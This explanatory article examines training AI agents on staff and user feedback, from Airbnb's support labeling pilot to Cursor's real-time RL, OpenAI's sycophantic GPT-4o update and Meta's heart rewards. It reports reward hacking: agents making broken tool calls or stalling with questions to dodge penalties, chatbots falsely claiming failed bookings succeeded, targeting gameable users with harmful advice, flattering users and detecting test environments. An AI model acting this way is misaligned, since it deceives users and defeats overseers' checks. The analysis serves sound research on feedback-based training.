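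Zhao and colleagues compared three sets of models. In the table below, recall@75 is the share of relevant documents ranked in the top 75, and precision@8 is the share of the top eight documents that are relevant. Citation overlap is the number of documents that both the AI and the human cited, divided by the number that either cited.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
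| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The gain in precision means about 3.3 of the eight documents were relevant, up from 2.9. Citation overlap is still low. If the AI and a worker each cited four documents and had one in common, they would score 0.14.

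People preferred the retrained system's reply in 60% of comparisons and the original system's in 33%. Staff also adopted drafts 4.5% more often, although Zhao and colleagues don't give the starting rate.

The paper's headline figures, such as an 11.7% gain in recall, compare the live-trained models with the original ones. Models trained on offline labels had already achieved between 41% (for citations) and 70% (for precision) of these gains. Apart from faster updates, the benefit of live labeling over offline labeling is therefore much smaller than the headline figures.

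The gain also seems to depend on the drafting model. In a separate test, training on live labels raised helpfulness from 0.38 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for Llama 3.3 70B. A company that already uses a strong model should probably expect a gain closer to that of the 70B model.

### Preferred is not the same as usable

Training on preferences alone had a side effect. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept only pairs in which staff had called one draft "better" or "significantly better", then added the condition that the worker had adopted the draft:

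| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted drafts only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Using preferences alone made the drafts more helpful but their citations worse. Also requiring that staff had adopted the draft gave the best citations and kept about a third of the gain in helpfulness. Rankings only compare drafts, while adoption gives something like a minimum standard for a usable one, so in the refund case the filter would discard the pair of €120 drafts.

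The helpfulness score may overstate how much the filter reduces helpfulness. Part of the score comes from a model trained on human preferences, so training a drafting model on preferences is a good way to raise it, whether or not the replies improve. The other part comes from GPT-4, which answers seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Each part agreed with experts about 80% of the time.

A hurried worker may adopt a draft without checking its sources, so adoption is an imperfect sign of quality. The filter also favors easy cases. If the AI rarely writes a usable draft about flexible bookings, few of those cases will enter the training data, even though the model handles them poorly.

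### Should staff label at once or later?

Support staff in live chat don't have time to add four labels between messages, so Zhao and colleagues compared labeling during a case with labeling after it, on about 2,000 cases. Reviewers then checked whether the labels were consistent with the staff member's reply. Timing made almost no difference for preference, adoption or relevance labels. For missing-knowledge labels, reviewers found 76.5% consistent when staff labeled during the case and 63.9% when they labeled afterward.

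A worker can reread two drafts an hour later and still say which is better, but she may have forgotten which policy page she looked up. Zhao and colleagues recommend that workers record missing knowledge immediately, when response times allow, and add the other labels after replying.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the two percentages average the verdicts of human reviewers and a language model. Agreement rose from 70.3% to 76.8% in the human reviewers' verdicts, which is 6.5 points, or about half of the reported 12.6-point improvement. It rose by 18.5 points in the language model's verdicts.

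Labeling also takes time, even if staff can choose when to do it. The median times for the four labels add up to just under six minutes per case, and the means to almost 16, perhaps because some workers left a form open while doing something else. At 11 cases a day, labeling would take about one hour by the medians and nearly three by the means. Zhao and colleagues report that staff who labeled were about as productive as those who didn't, but they give no figures, and they warn that workers could tire of labeling over a longer period. They suggest making labels optional and asking for them mainly when the AI is uncertain or reviewers disagree.

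### What do the agreement scores measure?

Zhao and colleagues also use agreement to argue that live labels are better than offline ones. Agreement rose from 63.5% to 83.2% for preferences, from 72.1% to 77.5% for adoption, and from 43.6% to 92.3% for relevance.

These scores measure whether a label fits the reply that the worker sent, not whether either was right. A new support worker who knows only the standard policy might send the customer €120 and mark that policy as relevant. Her labels would match her reply perfectly, but they would teach the system her mistake. A better check would have two workers label the same case independently, but Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison.

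The improvement in preference labels may not be reliable. In the timing study, which used the same labeling tool, agreement on preferences was about 67% whether staff labeled immediately or later. That is much closer to the offline figure than to the 83.2% in the main comparison.

Using the language model as a reviewer also needs stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues justify averaging its verdicts with those of human reviewers by reporting a correlation above 0.90 between the two. The correlation comes from only eight pairs of averages, one for each of the four labels at each of the two times. It shows that the model and the human reviewers both found some kinds of label more consistent than others, but not that they flagged the same cases, as filtering requires.

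The test used to score the models favors the live-trained ones over the offline-trained ones. Zhao and colleagues trained on the earlier 90% of the live-labeled cases and tested on the last 10%, so the same staff, using the same tool, produced both the training labels and the test answers. The live-trained models can therefore learn the group's habits as well as Airbnb's policies. The live labels were probably also more recent. Recency is a benefit of faster updates, but it isn't evidence that people label more accurately during live work.

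Some of the advantage may come from the filter rather than the live labels. Without the automatic filter, the live-trained models scored 0.670 on recall, 0.394 on precision and 0.112 on citations, exactly the same as the offline-trained models. Zhao and colleagues don't comment on the match. If it is a coincidence, live labels without the filter were no better than offline ones on these measures. The two tables may instead partly report the same run.

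Both comparisons appear to include the same live-trained system with the filter on, but it scored 0.713 on helpfulness in one and 0.703 in the other, and 0.410 and 0.402 on precision. If results vary by about 0.01 between runs, its 0.016 lead in precision over the offline-trained models could be mostly noise. Its 0.038 lead in recall is more convincing. The pilot gives good evidence that a support team can collect useful labels during real work and use them to update its models quickly, but weak evidence that live labels are more accurate than offline ones.

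### What if users only press thumbs-down?

NVIDIA asked much less of its employees. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that answers employees' questions about subjects such as benefits and company policies. Employees can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a reason. A routing model sends each question to one of seven specialized components, and another model rewrites the question for the search.

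In three months, they left 729 positive and 495 negative ratings. The assistant received about 2,000 questions a week, so they rated fewer than one in twenty answers.

A thumbs-down doesn't show which component failed, so the developers had to investigate. In one case, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada offers, and the router sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The developers found 26 such routing errors among the 495 complaints and estimated that another 16 or so came from faulty rewriting. They left the remaining 91.5% in a category called "other". Airbnb's labels for relevance and missing knowledge would probably have explained some of these, but labeling would have taken several minutes per case.

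An automatic judge used to help find routing errors flagged 140 questions, of which only 32 had gone to the wrong component. Shukla and colleagues write that the judge detected routing errors accurately at a rate of 77%, but 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms (108 of 140).

NVIDIA trained a smaller router on the 32 corrections and 729 other examples. It was right 96% of the time, as often as the model it replaced, which had nearly nine times as many parameters. It also responded faster, in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Since the corrections made up only 4% of the examples, the smaller router's accuracy was probably mainly due to the rest of the data.

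To train the rewriting model, the developers chose four complaints and had a large language model generate 5,000 similar examples. After training on most of these, a small model rewrote 77.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the larger model already in use. The test questions came from the same generated set, so they were also variations on the four complaints, and the result may not apply to the other questions employees ask.

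### Sending each label to the part that needs repair

A customer-service system for a financial platform makes fuller use of its staff's knowledge. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe what happens when the AI can't resolve a conversation and passes it to a person. The worker sees the AI's attempted reply, up to 50 help articles that its search found, and any business rules that it applied. What happens to her label depends on what went wrong:

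- If the search found the right article but ranked it too low, the article becomes a training example for the ranking model, together with seven wrong articles.
- If a business rule was misleading, developers correct the conditions under which it applies.
- If the AI had the right information but chose the wrong answer, the two answers become a preference pair.
- If nothing in the list answers the question, staff improve the search or add to the help articles.

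Developers replay recorded conversations to test each change before they release it. In the refund case, if they found the flexible-rate policy in thirtieth place, they would need to train the ranking model. Training would not help if the policy had never been written down.

This sorting matters because the obvious repair, replacing the AI's language model, may not fix the problem. On 309 test questions, switching language models changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The search included the right article among its 50 candidates 97% of the time, but the ranking model put it first only 56% of the time.

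Wu and colleagues therefore retrained the ranking model, and separately trained the model that makes the final choice on 117 preference pairs. They tested the changes on 200 conversations that they had kept out of training:

| System | Conversations handled correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Original models | 173 (86.5%) |
| Retrained ranking model | 177 (88.5%) |
| Retrained final-choice model | 181 (90.5%) |
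| Both | 185 (92.5%) |

The effects of the two repairs seem to add up, although the evidence for the first is a difference of four conversations, and Wu and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. More importantly, the training examples came from selected past conversations and failures found during replays, not from labels staff made while working. The experiment supports finding the faulty component first, but it doesn't show how good the live labels are.

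After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 conversations from the new system and 1,508 from an older one, and judged 89.5% of the new system's correct, compared with 79.0% of the older system's. The two systems served customers who arrived by different routes, so differences between the customers may explain part of the gap.

Collecting labels only after a handoff also misses wrong answers that customers believe. Those customers have no reason to ask for a person, so no worker sees their cases. Airbnb's pilot partly avoided this because its staff handled every labeled case themselves and saw good drafts as well as bad ones.

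### What has Airbnb said since?

*Eval-driven development*, a guide by Airbnb engineers including Girme, Miller and Zhao, sets stricter standards for automatic judges. It advises teams to compare a judge with people on 50 to 100 examples, including bad ones, and to revise it until percentage agreement reaches the high 80s or 90s. In a worked example, a judge that agrees with a product manager 78% of the time is "not good enough". It had been marking accurate paraphrases as unfaithful to the source, and clearer instructions raised its agreement to 88%. By that standard, the pilot's helpfulness judges, at about 80%, also needed more work.

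In the guide, Girme and colleagues also tell teams to settle experts' disagreements about labels before automating anything, and to appoint one person to make the final decision. This would catch some of the errors that the pilot's agreement scores miss. If one worker applies the standard policy to flexible bookings and another doesn't, comparing their labels reveals the conflict even when each worker is consistent.

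Meanwhile, fewer cases reach support staff. Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of customer support issues without a person in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33% the quarter before, according to analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Support costs per booking fell 17% in a year, which the analysts attribute largely to AI. Neither figure measures how much staff labels contributed or how many of those issues the AI resolved correctly.

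Support staff don't label cases that the AI handles alone, so their labels increasingly describe the harder cases. A model trained only on those labels could get worse at simple cases without anyone noticing. Airbnb continuously samples live conversations for quality checks. In the guide's example, a team samples 5% of live conversations each day, runs automatic checks and judges on them, and sends the flagged ones to people, who could still miss a wrong refund if the judge accepts it.

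## What goes wrong when users' reactions become the reward?

Airbnb's labels take support staff several minutes per case. Users give other feedback in almost no time, by keeping or undoing a code edit, pressing thumbs-up, or writing back to complain. Companies collect these reactions in huge numbers, and some use them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model then learns to do whatever gets a favorable reaction. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the work doesn't improve.

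### A reward for being accepted

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

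$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when $p is lower$. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer to dismiss.

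Acceptance can also be too easy to get. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning instead led the model to pad the code with comments, so GitHub began to penalize unnecessary ones.

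### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the steps:

1. Software in the code editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
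3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version, or checkpoint, runs through Cursor's tests, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model also sometimes detects that an environment is fake and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

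The hurry comes from the mathematics. Training of this kind relies on the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the situation (the user's code and request), $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$. Training with this formula makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The average must cover actions the current model chose. Suppose Monday's model often renamed variables without being asked, but training has since removed the habit. Training Tuesday's model on Monday's data would keep penalizing that habit and miss any new ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the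 point where it helps.

Meta has some evidence that fresh data matters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a chat model, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, training on the fresher conversations raised the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%. Both models wrote new replies during training, so the experiment measured only the effect of stale conversations. Stale replies would probably do more damage.

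Cursor tested its method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get one version or the other:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two measures improved modestly, and Cursor gives no starting rates. Both track users' reactions, which the training rewarded, so the improvements are good evidence that the training worked as intended but weaker evidence that the code was better in ways users didn't notice.

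### Two ways Composer avoided a penalty

Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, such as one to a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data, which seems reasonable, since a broken call contains no code to judge. But the model learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail.

Cursor hasn't published Composer's rewards, but the example values for Tab show how this could happen. Suppose a successful task earns 0.75 and a failed one −0.25:

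| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, left out of training | Broken call, counted as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |

On a task with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt loses 0.15 on average and a broken call loses nothing. Training never rewarded the broken calls directly. It made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, the broken calls became more likely. Cursor's repair was to include them as negative examples. In the table, an honest attempt then beats a broken call whenever it has any chance of success. (Cursor's later hints at the faulty step, used for Composer 2.5, correct wrong tool calls more directly.)

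The arithmetic is the same as for Tab, where a reward of 0 for showing nothing makes sense because a programmer who is typing loses nothing when no suggestion appears. A programmer who has asked for a bug fix does lose something when the agent doesn't attempt one. A refund agent that can pass cases to a person could have the same problem if the company trains it only on the cases the agent handles itself. It would learn to hand over anything difficult. If the company instead counted every handover as a failure, the agent would guess at refunds it doesn't understand, so the company would have to judge whether each handover was necessary.

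Composer's other way of gaming the reward was harder to spot. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually make another question score worse than an edit. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened. They changed the reward until the rate stabilized, but they don't publish the new formula.

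At Meta, using users' reactions as the reward led to too few clarifying questions rather than too many. Nie and colleagues found that people often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favored long answers over questions. Both problems arose because neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

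### Do real users catch a cheating model?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the rewards come from real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

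That last "if" assumes the point in dispute, and Cursor's example gives the argument only limited support. Users who wanted code and kept getting questions had good reason to be annoyed, yet the reward still favored the questions. Cursor caught the problem because its staff were monitoring the editing rate.

The argument does hold for faults that users notice and react to in time. A programmer whose program crashes will undo the edit or paste the error message into the chat, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But the programmer may not notice that the agent has introduced a security hole or hidden an error instead of fixing it. The edit then stays in the code and counts as a success.

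### When the user can't see the mistake

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of situation with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, which is close to the refund case, a user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see this error and tends to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentions it.

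The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to be safe, and a second copy of the model played the user. They then repeated one cycle many times: collect conversations, mark the best as thumbs-up and the worst as thumbs-down, and train with KTO, the method for single approvals. The chatbot learned three ways to avoid bad news:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
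- It tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if the tool call had never happened, perhaps by asking for more details.

In other tasks, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted support for it, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

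A model can learn harmful behavior from user feedback even when very few users reward it. Williams and colleagues tested this in the task where users ask for personal advice. They made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from the descriptions of their character and responded to them that way, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly change, so a company could easily miss the problem.

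Mixing in standard safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training had mixed results. In the booking task, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, and adding the safety data even improved them without removing the harmful advice.

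These results depend on how the simulated users behaved. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they call one of their four tasks unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, so honesty was never rewarded. In real use, most bookings succeed, and some customers who were lied to would come back furious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training on approval can teach a model to lie when lying is rewarded, but it tells us little about how often a deployed agent would do so. The 2% result also suggests that a company can't rule out the problem by showing that most of its users give sensible feedback.

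For a refund agent, the equivalent would be telling a customer that the money is on its way after the payment call has failed. The customer presses thumbs-up that day and finds out a week later that the payment didn't go through.

### When users like the mistake

In April 2025, OpenAI had the opposite problem, a fault that users could see and, in testing, seemed to like. The company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. The updated GPT-4o went further. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

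OpenAI trains its models on a mix of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

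Changes to a reward can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval gives the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If approval makes up a share $w$ of the total and the main reward makes up the rest, the honest reply scores $0.6 - 0.2w$ and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.3w$. The honest reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.2. Two changes that each give approval a share of 0.15 would both pass if OpenAI tested them separately. Together they raise the share to 0.30, and the flattering reply scores 0.59 to the honest reply's 0.54.

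OpenAI's offline tests before the launch looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If a model has learned to win approval through flattery, a test that measures approval will show an improvement.

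The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

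Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. They also report, citing four employees, that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. If so, a longer-term measure would have favored the sycophantic model too. The rollback may not have fully solved the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to the article these included the version that OpenAI had just restored.

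In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. Testers' impressions alone would be enough to block one, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. The commitment to block releases matters most, because OpenAI had overruled a warning in April.

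### Later evidence from real users

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. Meta's experience suggests that flattery is only one of the ways to earn approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would react to a reply with a heart. They then added the predicted chance of a heart to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with either a small or a larger weight, and tested the results on real users:

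| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the larger weight sometimes said it in every reply, particularly when the user's message was unclear. Both trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline.

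According to the paper's introduction, the 28% increase in hearts came without a loss of helpfulness or safety, but the results show a clear loss of helpfulness. Users give hearts to only about one reply in 1,000, so the increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

The model that predicted hearts was accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a good record of prediction offers little protection once training optimizes for the signal being predicted.

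Nie and colleagues saw a similar failure in Meta's social chatbots, where the goal was to keep people chatting. A reward model trained on conversations with real users scored the twelfth version higher than the one before it in 70.7% of comparisons, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. It uses predicted thumbs-up only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward.

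Users sometimes approve of things that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner. In more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In a separate sample of conversations, some people who had sent messages Claude wrote regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." The researchers couldn't follow the same users from rating to regret, so we don't know how many would change their minds, but the results do show that a high rating is poor evidence that such a conversation helped the user.

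### Which reaction makes the best reward?

The signals differ in how soon they arrive and in how an agent can earn them with poor work:

| Signal | When it arrives | How poor work can earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | Seconds | Small, safe suggestions, or a draft that only looks right |
| Persistence | Hours to weeks | Mistakes in work that nobody rereads |
| Stated satisfaction | Minutes to hours | Flattery, or a false report of success |
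| Return visits | Days to weeks | Conversation that people enjoy but don't benefit from |
| Checked outcome | Days to months | Mistakes that the check doesn't cover |

Whether users keep an agent's code is usually a better signal than whether they first accept it, because they have had time to find mistakes. Cursor measures this with a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed periods. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe combining it with a language model that reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction. They count a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and a user pasting an error report as a reliable sign of failure. The error report is safer evidence, since moving on can also mean giving up.

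Cursor looks for consistent movement across several such measures instead of optimizing one. This helps when the measures have different weaknesses. For example, a model that makes only trivial edits may do well on acceptance, but its users will still be dissatisfied. But if all the measures depend on the same person's knowledge, one mistaken belief can distort them all. A customer who wrongly believes the refund has gone through will accept the reply, say thank you and leave the case closed.

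The best evidence is the outcome itself, such as whether the right amount reached the customer's account. But outcomes take time to observe, and training needs fresh data. If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours and waited 30 days to see whether code survived, the feedback would be about a model 144 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect some of this delay anyway as agents take on longer tasks. They predict less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

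A company can still check quick signals, such as customer ratings, against outcomes it learns later. If ratings rise for three months while the share of correct refunds stays flat, the ratings have stopped measuring what the company cares about, and it should give them less weight.

How a company combines the signals also matters. In a weighted sum, a high enough score for charm can offset a wrong refund. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, under which a reply would get credit for hearts only if it also scored high on helpfulness. Similarly, a travel company could have software check each refund against the policy and the payment record, and count the customer's thumbs-up only when the refund matches both. The agent could still learn from customers which replies are clear and polite, but it would get no reward for falsely promising money.

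## How much wrong feedback can a learning agent tolerate?

A company that trains its agent on people's reactions will train on some wrong ones. The damage depends less on how many there are than on whether they favor the same kind of output, because only random errors average out over enough cases.

### The same error rate with different results

Suppose attentive reviewers comparing a correct refund reply with a wrong one choose the correct one 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39.

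Now suppose 20% of the labels flip at random, perhaps because people click the wrong button. Most of the correct choices survive, and a few wrong ones flip to correct:

$$0.80 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.68$$

The inferred reward gap falls to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, but the correct reply still ranks first. That remains true at any random flip rate below 50%.

Suppose a share $b$ of reviewers are biased and always choose the wrong reply because it is more agreeable, while the rest choose the correct one 80% of the time. The correct reply then wins $0.80(1-b)$ of the comparisons, which is less than half once $b$ exceeds 37.5%.

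| Share of labels or reviewers affected | Correct reply wins, random flips | Reward gap | Correct reply wins, biased reviewers | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 48% | −0.08 |

At 20% the two kinds of error look much alike, but at 40% the biased reviewers have reversed the order, and collecting more data makes the wrong reply more likely to win. The correct reply would still win a majority by luck about 31% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only about 1 time in 30,000 with 10,000 comparisons.

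A low overall error rate offers little protection if the errors are concentrated in one type of case. If flexible bookings make up 5% of cases and reviewers get 60% of those wrong, only 3% of all labels are wrong, but the agent learns the wrong policy for flexible bookings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious users can also shift a model through ordinary feedback.

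Errors in real data are often biased in one direction, as users' liking for GPT-4o's flattery suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the inconsistencies in two datasets of human ratings were systematic. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why an accurate reader still collects bad lessons

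When an agent learns from what users write, another model usually has to decide which reactions mean success. Suppose 30% of the agent's attempts succeed, and this reading model accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It is right 83% of the time. The share of failures among the accepted attempts is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.14}{0.41} \approx 0.34$$

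The reading model misclassifies only a fifth of the failures as successes, but there are more than twice as many failures as successes, so about a third of the lessons teach the agent to repeat a failure.

Bad lessons can also lead to more bad lessons. If they reduce the agent's success rate to 10%, two-thirds of the lessons the reading model produces will come from failures, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

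### Learning every night for up to a year

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when this process repeats for weeks or months. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day. Each night, a judge chose the attempts that seemed good enough to learn from, and software trained the model to imitate them. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, which the model used the next day. Kongsilp did 127 of these runs, some lasting a year.

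Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy what a user asks for. Kongsilp tested each agent regularly on 50 tasks it never trained on and scored it from 0 to 100. The agents started at about 13. The first experiment compared several judges over two weeks:

| Judge | What it used to accept an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63.2 |
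| Stated verdict | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The agent itself | Its record of the attempt | 27.0 |
| The agent itself, with feedback | Its record and the user's words | 23.1 |
| None (no training) | Nothing | 14.2 |

Training on the true outcome sets an upper bound that few deployed systems could match. Agents that judged their own work improved almost as fast at first as those trained on true outcomes. After a week, they averaged 55 when they judged without the user's words and 45 when they judged with them. Then they declined. In a year-long version, agents that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5, while the one agent trained on true outcomes finished at 61. None of the four adapter designs tested prevented the decline.

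The stated verdict produced at most seven lessons per run, yet three of its five agents reached 54 or more. A few correct lessons were enough because the skill was simple. Before training, agents bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they bought something in 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. They had mainly learned to finish the purchase, so the results may not apply to subtler skills such as choosing the right refund policy.

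### When the user is only being polite

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions. It received the request, the user's words and the user's next action, but never the agent's work. The model was frozen throughout each run, so training the agent couldn't make it more lenient.

In the first version, simulated users reacted plainly to the result, and the agents averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 62.0 for the true outcome. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so they might thank the agent, complain, give up politely, reply vaguely or move on without a word.

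With these users, a second version of the reading model scored polite replies as successes. Three of its five agents fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. Each of those three had learned from between one and three attempts in which the user gave up politely. In one, the agent had bought nothing and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reading model gave this the top score, with 92% confidence.

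The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If the user only thanks the agent for its effort, hedges, is sarcastic or says nothing, the reading model abstains and the agent doesn't train on the attempt. On recorded reactions, this version misread polite complaints and give-ups as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. It also accepted 59% of plain statements of satisfaction, down from 70%. The comparison favors the new version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the old one fail and gave it labeling instructions with an almost identical example.

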